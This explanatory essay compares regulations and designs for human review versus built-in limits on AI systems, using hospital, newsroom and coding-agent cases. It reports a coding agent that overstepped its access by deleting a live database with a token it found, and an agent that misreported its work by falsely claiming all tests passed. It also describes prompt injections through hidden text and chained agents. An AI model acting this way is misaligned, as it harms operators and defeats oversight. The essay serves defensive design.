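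The FDA's approach rewards developers for showing their evidence and spares simple reference tools a long approval process. Its weakness is that the fourth condition requires only that a professional be able to review the evidence. A nurse may have the evidence on screen and still accept the advice without reading it. If the software is exempt, the FDA doesn't test it before release, and nobody has to test how often the nurse catches wrong advice.

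American stock trading has the opposite arrangement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010, after some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks. A broker with market access must have automated controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others.

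The broker sets the limits and must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, with some exceptions. People choose the limits, watch trades afterwards and review the whole system at least once a year, but they don't approve each order. The chief executive must certify each year that the system complies.

A failure at Knight Capital, a large American broker, shows why the timing matters. On 1 August 2012, faulty software sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. In 2013 it paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

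According to the SEC, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but hadn't linked it to any control that could stop orders. Its main risk-monitoring tool relied on people to watch it. Before the market opened, another system sent staff 97 emails about the underlying error. Nobody acted on them, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, so they aren't a fair test of whether staff respond to warnings. Even an attentive employee could have done little at 1,500 orders a second, whereas an enforced limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately.

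The SEC's rule still depends on brokers choosing suitable limits, because it requires controls that are "reasonably designed" but doesn't set one maximum order size for all brokers. A loose limit can let a costly mistake through, as happened at Citigroup's London desk, which was subject to British rules. The American rule requires limits on total exposure as well as checks on single orders, which would help with a mistake made up of many trades that each look acceptable.

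The two American rules suit different kinds of error. Software can check an order against a limit far faster than a person can read the order. The FDA leaves the less clear-cut question of whether a treatment suits a patient to a professional. But clinical advice also involves strict limits, such as a maximum dose, and the exemption doesn't require the software to enforce them.

### Limits and approval points for AI agents

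The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, combines human review with constraints built into the system. The framework is voluntary, but existing laws still apply to what a company's AI agents do.

The framework first advises organisations to choose suitable tasks for agents and limit what can go wrong. An agent should have access only to the tools and data its task requires, and the organisation should be able to identify the agent and trace its actions. At the hospital, an agent that orders medicines might be unable to use email or change the dose table.

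The second part is about human approval. Organisations should decide which actions need it, especially those that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, such as deleting data or making a payment. Unusual behaviour can also be a reason to stop and ask. The hospital might let the agent reorder bandages on its own but require a pharmacist's approval for methotrexate. The pharmacist then has fewer requests to review, and the limits on the agent's access apply even if the pharmacist doesn't read those requests carefully.

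The framework also addresses automation bias more practically than the AI Act does. It recommends approval requests that are easy to understand, training in how agents commonly fail, and regular audits of whether human oversight is working. An organisation that followed this advice would have a good chance of discovering a reviewer who approves everything. But the framework does not specify what share of errors reviewers should catch. The audits are also not a legal duty, so organisations with little interest in whether their oversight works are less likely to run them.

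### What the rules take for granted about reviewers

All these rules put their main duties on organisations and not on the individual reviewer. This should make it harder for a hospital or a bank to treat one employee's signature as its entire defence, although it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the person who signed. The rules differ more in what they require as evidence that a reviewer can do the job:

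| Rule | Controls in the system | Role for people | Evidence about reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Safer design, then further controls; tools for oversight | Oversee, override and stop the system | Competence, training and authority; no required catch rate |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None specified | Reconsider a decision when someone contests it | Meaningful involvement, according to regulators; no required catch rate |
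| FDA exemption | Information that explains a recommendation | Judge the recommendation independently | The software must make review possible; nobody has to measure it |
| Market access rule | Automatic rejection of orders that exceed limits | Set limits and review the controls | Annual review of the controls; nobody has to approve each order |
| Singapore's framework | Limited tools, data and permissions | Approve important actions | Regular audits, recommended but voluntary |

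The AI Act has more specific testing requirements for high-risk AI systems than for the people who oversee them. Providers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the systems "effectively", but it doesn't specify how to measure whether they can. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works in practice.

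The hospital could easily pass a checklist, because its pharmacist is qualified and trained, can reject any draft, and has read a warning about automation bias. The checklist would not show that the pharmacist has 29 seconds for each draft, or approves many of them unread.

An experiment would be more informative, but it takes time. Suppose the hospital plants one dangerous draft a day, so that errors don't become noticeably more common. After 50 days, the pharmacist has caught 40 of the 50 planted drafts. The best estimate of the catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. A small clinic with 20 drafts a day couldn't plant even one a day without making errors much more common.

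A legal minimum for the catch rate would create another problem, because a pharmacist could meet it by rejecting every draft. Regulators would need to limit false blocks too, and the right balance differs between a cancer drug and a skin cream. They could instead require each organisation to set its own targets for both rates in advance and publish its results, much as the AI Act requires providers to set thresholds for their systems. That requirement would go further than any of the five rules and come close to Ben Green's proposal that agencies show evidence that their oversight works before they use an algorithm.

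## How can a designer decide which control a task needs?

The hospital is largely free by law to decide how much to rely on its pharmacist and how much on its dose table. Seven questions can settle most of that choice. The designer should ask them separately about each possible harm. For example, the hospital's system could give a patient a fatal dose, undertreat women's pain or read psychiatric notes it isn't authorized to use, and each of these needs a different control.

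### Seven questions to ask in order

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a reviewer see the harm in a single output? | Review may work | Constrain the data or the computation, and audit many outputs together |
| 2. Can someone undo the harm? | Correction afterwards may be enough | Something has to stop the output before it takes effect |
| 3. Is there time to look? | A person can approve each output | Use a constraint, with limits that people set beforehand |
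| 4. Does the volume fit the reviewers' capacity? | People can check everything | Constrain the system or have it produce less |
| 5. Can someone state precisely what to forbid? | Use a hard constraint, even if people also review | Use review, a learned constraint or both |
| 6. Does the decision need judgement, or someone answerable for it? | Keep a person with the power to decide | A constraint may work alone |
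| 7. Will anyone try to cause the harm? | Put hard limits on what the system can reach | Error rates from ordinary use are a fair guide |

Review alone is acceptable if nobody can state a precise rule and reviewers can see the harm, have time to check every output and face no attacker. It may also be enough when a precise rule exists but the harm is too small and too easy to correct to justify building the rule into the system.

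A task needs a constraint if people can't see the harm by looking at single outputs, or if outputs take effect too quickly or there are too many for people to check. The constraint is enough on its own only if someone can state the rule precisely and no case needs an exception.

Many tasks need both human review and built-in constraints. Prescribing is one example, because a dose within the limit may still not suit the patient. A task also needs both if it could cause irreversible harm that nobody can define precisely, because the reviewer and the learned filter will each miss some cases.

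Sometimes no available control is good enough. If people can't check the outputs and nobody can state the rule, only a learned constraint is left. If that constraint misses too many bad outputs, given the harm they could cause, the organisation should give the system a smaller task.

The designer can also change some of the conditions that determine which control a task needs. For example, holding deleted files for two days makes a deletion reversible during that time, which may be easier than catching every mistaken deletion.

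### A newsroom's draft summaries

Suppose a newsroom uses AI to draft summaries of 40 of its own articles a day. An editor can compare each summary with the article in about ten minutes, or 6 hours 40 minutes a day in total, and can correct most mistakes even after publication. No precise rule defines a fair summary, and someone has to answer for what the newsroom publishes. Outsiders have little influence on the text because the newsroom's reporters wrote the articles. Review alone is therefore enough for most errors.

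The main danger is that the newsroom will produce more summaries because they are easy to generate. Checking 100 a day would take the editor almost 17 hours. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* reports that Scroll, an Indian news site, now limits how much AI-assisted output its staff review, because the close checking was tiring them. This newsroom could set its limit at 40 a day.

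The editor can't see every harm, though. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that you can tell whether a system overuses male pronouns from 10,000 translated texts, but not from one. Someone should therefore count the pronouns across a large batch of translations every few months. The newsroom can also require every quotation in a summary to appear word for word in the article. This rule is precise enough for software to check instantly, even on a busy day.

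If the newsroom starts using the system to summarise press releases or web pages, strangers can plant instructions in the text. The system should then have no access to unpublished stories and no way to publish anything itself.

### The hospital's medication suggestions

A pharmacist can recognise most wrong doses, but nobody can undo the worst of them. The hospital can state several rules precisely, so it should enforce them with the "weekly" form field, the dose table and an allergy check. Access controls should keep the system out of psychiatric notes, and an auditor should compare pain relief for men and women. A pharmacist still has to judge whether a permitted dose suits the patient.

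The hospital therefore needs both kinds of control but doesn't have the staff for both. One pharmacist can't properly read 1,000 drafts a day, and a filter that stops nine of the ten dangerous drafts still lets one through.

One solution is to start with fewer AI drafts. If the pharmacist spends six hours a day reading drafts at three minutes each, the AI can draft 120 prescriptions, and doctors write the other 880 as before. The pharmacist must approve each draft before it is released. The hospital can then relax this requirement one drug at a time. If the pharmacist has read 3,000 drafts for a drug and found none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous drafts is probably below 1 in 1,000, assuming the pharmacist would have recognised one. That may be low enough to release prescriptions for a skin cream on the constraints alone, but not for methotrexate. Even if a quarter of the drafts were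 for that cream, collecting the evidence would take 100 days.

This gives up most of the time the hospital hoped to save. The hospital could instead hire eight more pharmacists, but it shouldn't release the other 880 drafts unread and call the system supervised.

### A coding agent with access to a live database

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, wiped the database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage.

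No attacker was involved. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab relays Railway's description of what happened. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Railway kept data deleted through its website for 48 hours, but a deletion request sent directly to its programming interface took effect at once.

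Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). By 1 May, Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model for the deletion of his startup's database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) describes his complaint that Railway asked for no confirmation. Crane had chosen the agent, so he had a reason to blame something else, but the details mostly support him. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did, while a confirmation step might have failed because the agent could have confirmed its own request.

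For this task, a deletion command is easy to recognise, but it takes effect within seconds, and an agent may run hundreds of commands. The rule against deleting live data is precise, and outsiders may plant instructions in what the agent reads. All this calls for hard constraints. But some changes to a live database are legitimate, and an engineer has to judge those. The resulting controls are:

- The agent works on a copy of the database filled with invented customers, and its account can't change the live one.
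- The computer it runs on holds no tokens for the live system.
- The cloud provider delays deletions, and the company keeps backups under a separate account.
- The agent writes any change to the live database as a script. A named engineer approves it, and separate software runs exactly that script.
- The team can stop the agent and cancel its access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) treats these as separate operations, because a token may go on working after the agent has stopped.

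OpenAI also distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks, such as a second model that recommends escalation. It advises against relying only on advisory checks to prevent actions that must never happen automatically.

Written instructions are weaker still. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave coding agents a one-page file of rules and tested three of them at boundaries such as a forbidden part of a web service. In 90 steps with a software gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, twice despite having the rules file, and the gate blocked every attempt. In 45 runs with no gate and an unrelated file, forbidden requests reached the service seven times. These numbers are small, and a mistake in the setup prevented Dhuri from testing whether the rules file alone changed the agents' behaviour at these boundaries. One rule in the file also conflicted with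 the tasks, and one agent's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it followed that rule.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A designer who wants a quicker test can start with Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which concerns planted instructions. It lists three properties that an agent may have:

- A: it processes input from untrustworthy sources
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
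- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world

Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive data or systems, and it can change data or communicate externally. An attacker needs the first to get instructions in, the second to reach something valuable and the third to do something with it, so removing any one stops the attack. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised through human approval or another reliable check.

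A coding agent that can change a live database has B and C. Meta gives a similar example, an internal coding agent, and removes A by filtering what the agent reads according to who wrote it. Such filtering is difficult for many projects. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats every project file and all command output as untrusted, partly because any contributor can change the project's settings files. A live database may also contain text that customers typed, so an agent can acquire A by reading it. It is safer to remove B by giving the agent the copy with invented customers.

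The rule might not have protected PocketOS's database. If the agent had read only trusted files, it would have satisfied the rule but could still have deleted the database by mistake. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. The option of human approval is also weak if the approver behaves like Anthropic's testers, who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

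Several agents can each satisfy the rule but break it as a team. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a team of agents that pays a company's suppliers. One agent reads suppliers' emails, another checks invoices against private records, and a third makes payments. Instructions hidden in an email can pass from agent to agent until they reach one that can act on them. The designer therefore has to apply the rule to the whole team.

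Alhindi gave each agent access only to the tools it needed and had a small, formally verified operating-system kernel enforce those limits. On a standard set of tests, the share of planted instructions that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%, with no significant drop in completed tasks. But the kernel can't detect a false invoice, and an agent that is allowed to approve invoices can approve a false one, so a person still needs to check large payments.

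### Who may change a limit or override it

A hard constraint is only as good as the rule it applies, so someone has to be responsible for that rule. Carlucci and colleagues examined what AI developers publish about their internal controls. The documents describe mechanisms that enforce limits, such as lists of permitted commands, but don't name anyone who writes the policies behind them. They also give someone the power to widen a system's use temporarily, but don't name anyone with the matching power to narrow it. The companies may have such people without saying so.

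The hospital could instead let any pharmacist tighten a dose limit at once, but allow only the committee to loosen one. The committee would still have to review each tightening within days, because a limit that is too strict can also harm patients. Every temporary loosening should have an end date. An end date might have prevented Citigroup's London desk from keeping its 15% price limit for two years.

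Software updates can also change a limit unintentionally. OpenAI warns that an update may allow a read-only connection to change data, and recommends blocking the new action until the owner has reviewed it.

An override should apply to one case and then expire. A pharmacist might release a single dose for a patient with cancer, but shouldn't be able to switch off the rule for the whole ward. The person whose order the software blocked should not be the one to override the block, since whatever caused the mistake may still be affecting them. If a delay at night could kill the patient, a doctor might have to override alone and have a pharmacist check the decision in the morning.

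The record should contain the rule, the reason, the names of the people involved and the information they had. Loring and Baptista (2026) point out in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* that a record that someone "approved" an output may not show what they knew or whether they evaluated it independently. Good records also help the committee improve its rules. If doctors ask to override one limit 40 times in a month and pharmacists agree 38 times, the limit is probably wrong.

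### What the reviewer sees and approves

OpenAI recommends showing approvers what an action would do, what it would affect and where any data would go. An engineer may approve a request that reads "volumeDelete" and a string of letters, but would probably stop if it read "delete the live customer database and its backups".

The reviewer and the AI may also see different things in the same file. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a Connecticut case in which a man representing himself hid instructions in his court filings, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading them to agree with him. The trick failed because the court wasn't using AI to decide the filing, but a person reading the page would not have seen the hidden text. A system that reads documents should therefore show its reviewer the text it extracted.

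A reviewer can find some errors only by looking outside the document. In another of Hopkins's cases, AI-generated transcripts carried a real transcriber's name and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 differences and contacted the transcriber. A coding agent's report on its own work also needs an outside check. In 11 of 36 steps with Dhuri's rules file, one agent reported that it had finished and that all tests passed. The tests it had written itself did pass, but its code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

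A careful review doesn't help if somebody then sends a different version. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who told a court that he had found invented citations in an AI draft and prepared a corrected version, but the uncorrected draft was filed anyway. Software can prevent this by computing a fingerprint of the approved text and blocking anything that doesn't match it. Any later edit, even a comma, requires a new approval. For the database, the engineer should approve the exact script, not the agent's description of it.

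### How to test the controls

When the hospital plants dangerous drafts to measure what share of them its pharmacist catches, the drafts should resemble mistakes the system really makes, and the pharmacist should review them at the usual speed. Software can keep the planted drafts from reaching the ward by marking each one in a separate record.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, suggests testing human review with invented failures, known bad outputs and past near misses. The hospital may not know the right answer for a past case, so experts with plenty of time should work it out first. Comparing their answers with what pharmacists catch under normal pressure shows which errors the hospital's usual review misses.

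Only about one of the 120 drafts each day is dangerous, so planting even one a day would nearly double the number of errors, and the prevalence effect could make the measured catch rate too high. Planting one a week would reduce the distortion, but collecting 50 results would take almost a year.

Reid and colleagues also recommend tracking how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long each review takes, and how often reviewers escalate or override. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A pharmacist who approves a draft in four seconds hasn't read it, but one who takes ten minutes may have left it open during a phone call. A falling override rate could mean that the AI has improved or that the pharmacist has stopped objecting. If the pharmacist also catches a smaller share of the planted drafts, the second explanation is more likely.

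Built-in constraints need testing too. Someone should send the dose table an order for 100 mg, an order with no diagnosis and an order in the wrong units, and confirm that it blocks all three. A single failure of a hard constraint is a bug to fix, while a learned constraint needs enough test cases to estimate its error rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends including planted-instruction tests in the automatic checks that run when software changes, because filters, prompts and tools change.

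### When the system must slow down

Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. If requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

The hospital can use planted drafts to find this limit. If the pharmacist catches 85% of them at 20 drafts an hour and 60% at 30, the limit should be closer to 20. The hospital would need about 50 planted drafts at each speed to have a good chance of detecting a difference that large.

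Software should enforce the limit, because a manager with a long queue will be tempted to raise it. When the queue is full, the AI stops drafting and doctors write prescriptions themselves. The system must never release an unreviewed draft just because it has waited too long, since patients would have the least protection on the busiest days.

Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people to make without AI. The doctors already write 880 prescriptions this way, so they would be ready to take over.

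### What the controls cost

| Control | Main costs |
|---|---|
| Human review | Reviewers' time, and delay |
| Hard constraint | Writing and updating the rule; false blocks |
| Learned constraint | Building and testing it; false blocks and missed errors |
| Delayed deletion | Storage, and keeping data that someone wanted to remove |
| Planted errors | Time to create and review them, and to keep them from doing harm |

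Organisations often leave reviewers' time out of the calculation. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but needs fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced employee. With such a tool, the newsroom would lose more than three hours a day on its 40 summaries. The tool might still be worthwhile if the summaries were better.

Controls that make legitimate work too hard may also drive people to tools with less oversight, as OpenAI warns. A doctor who pastes a patient's record into a public chatbot loses the protection of both the dose table and the pharmacist. The hospital should therefore treat false blocks and long waits as safety problems.

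### Does a checklist only produce paperwork?

An organisation could answer all seven questions on a form and change nothing, and it may have a reason to. Under EU law, for example, publishers needn't label AI-written text on matters of public interest if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so a newsroom has an incentive to record a review that barely happened.

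Loring and Baptista, two lawyers who advise companies on AI, separate a control into the policy that describes it, the mechanism that carries it out and the evidence that the mechanism worked. They suggest following a real case through eight elements: what triggers the control, who acts, what information they have, what authority they have, when they act, what record they leave, what happens if they find a problem, and whether the organisation learns from it.

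Eight more headings could just make the form longer. Testing what the agent can do is better protection than describing it. PocketOS could have written "the agent has no access to live data" on a form and believed it, because nobody had noticed what the token could do. An engineer who searched the agent's computer for tokens and tried each one on a harmless live setting would have found the mistake in an afternoon.

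Such tests also take time, so an organisation should use them only for harms that justify the effort. The newsroom might test its quotation check once and plant a few false summaries each month. The hospital should test its dose table after every change, and the software company should try to break its agent's limits before giving it any new access.
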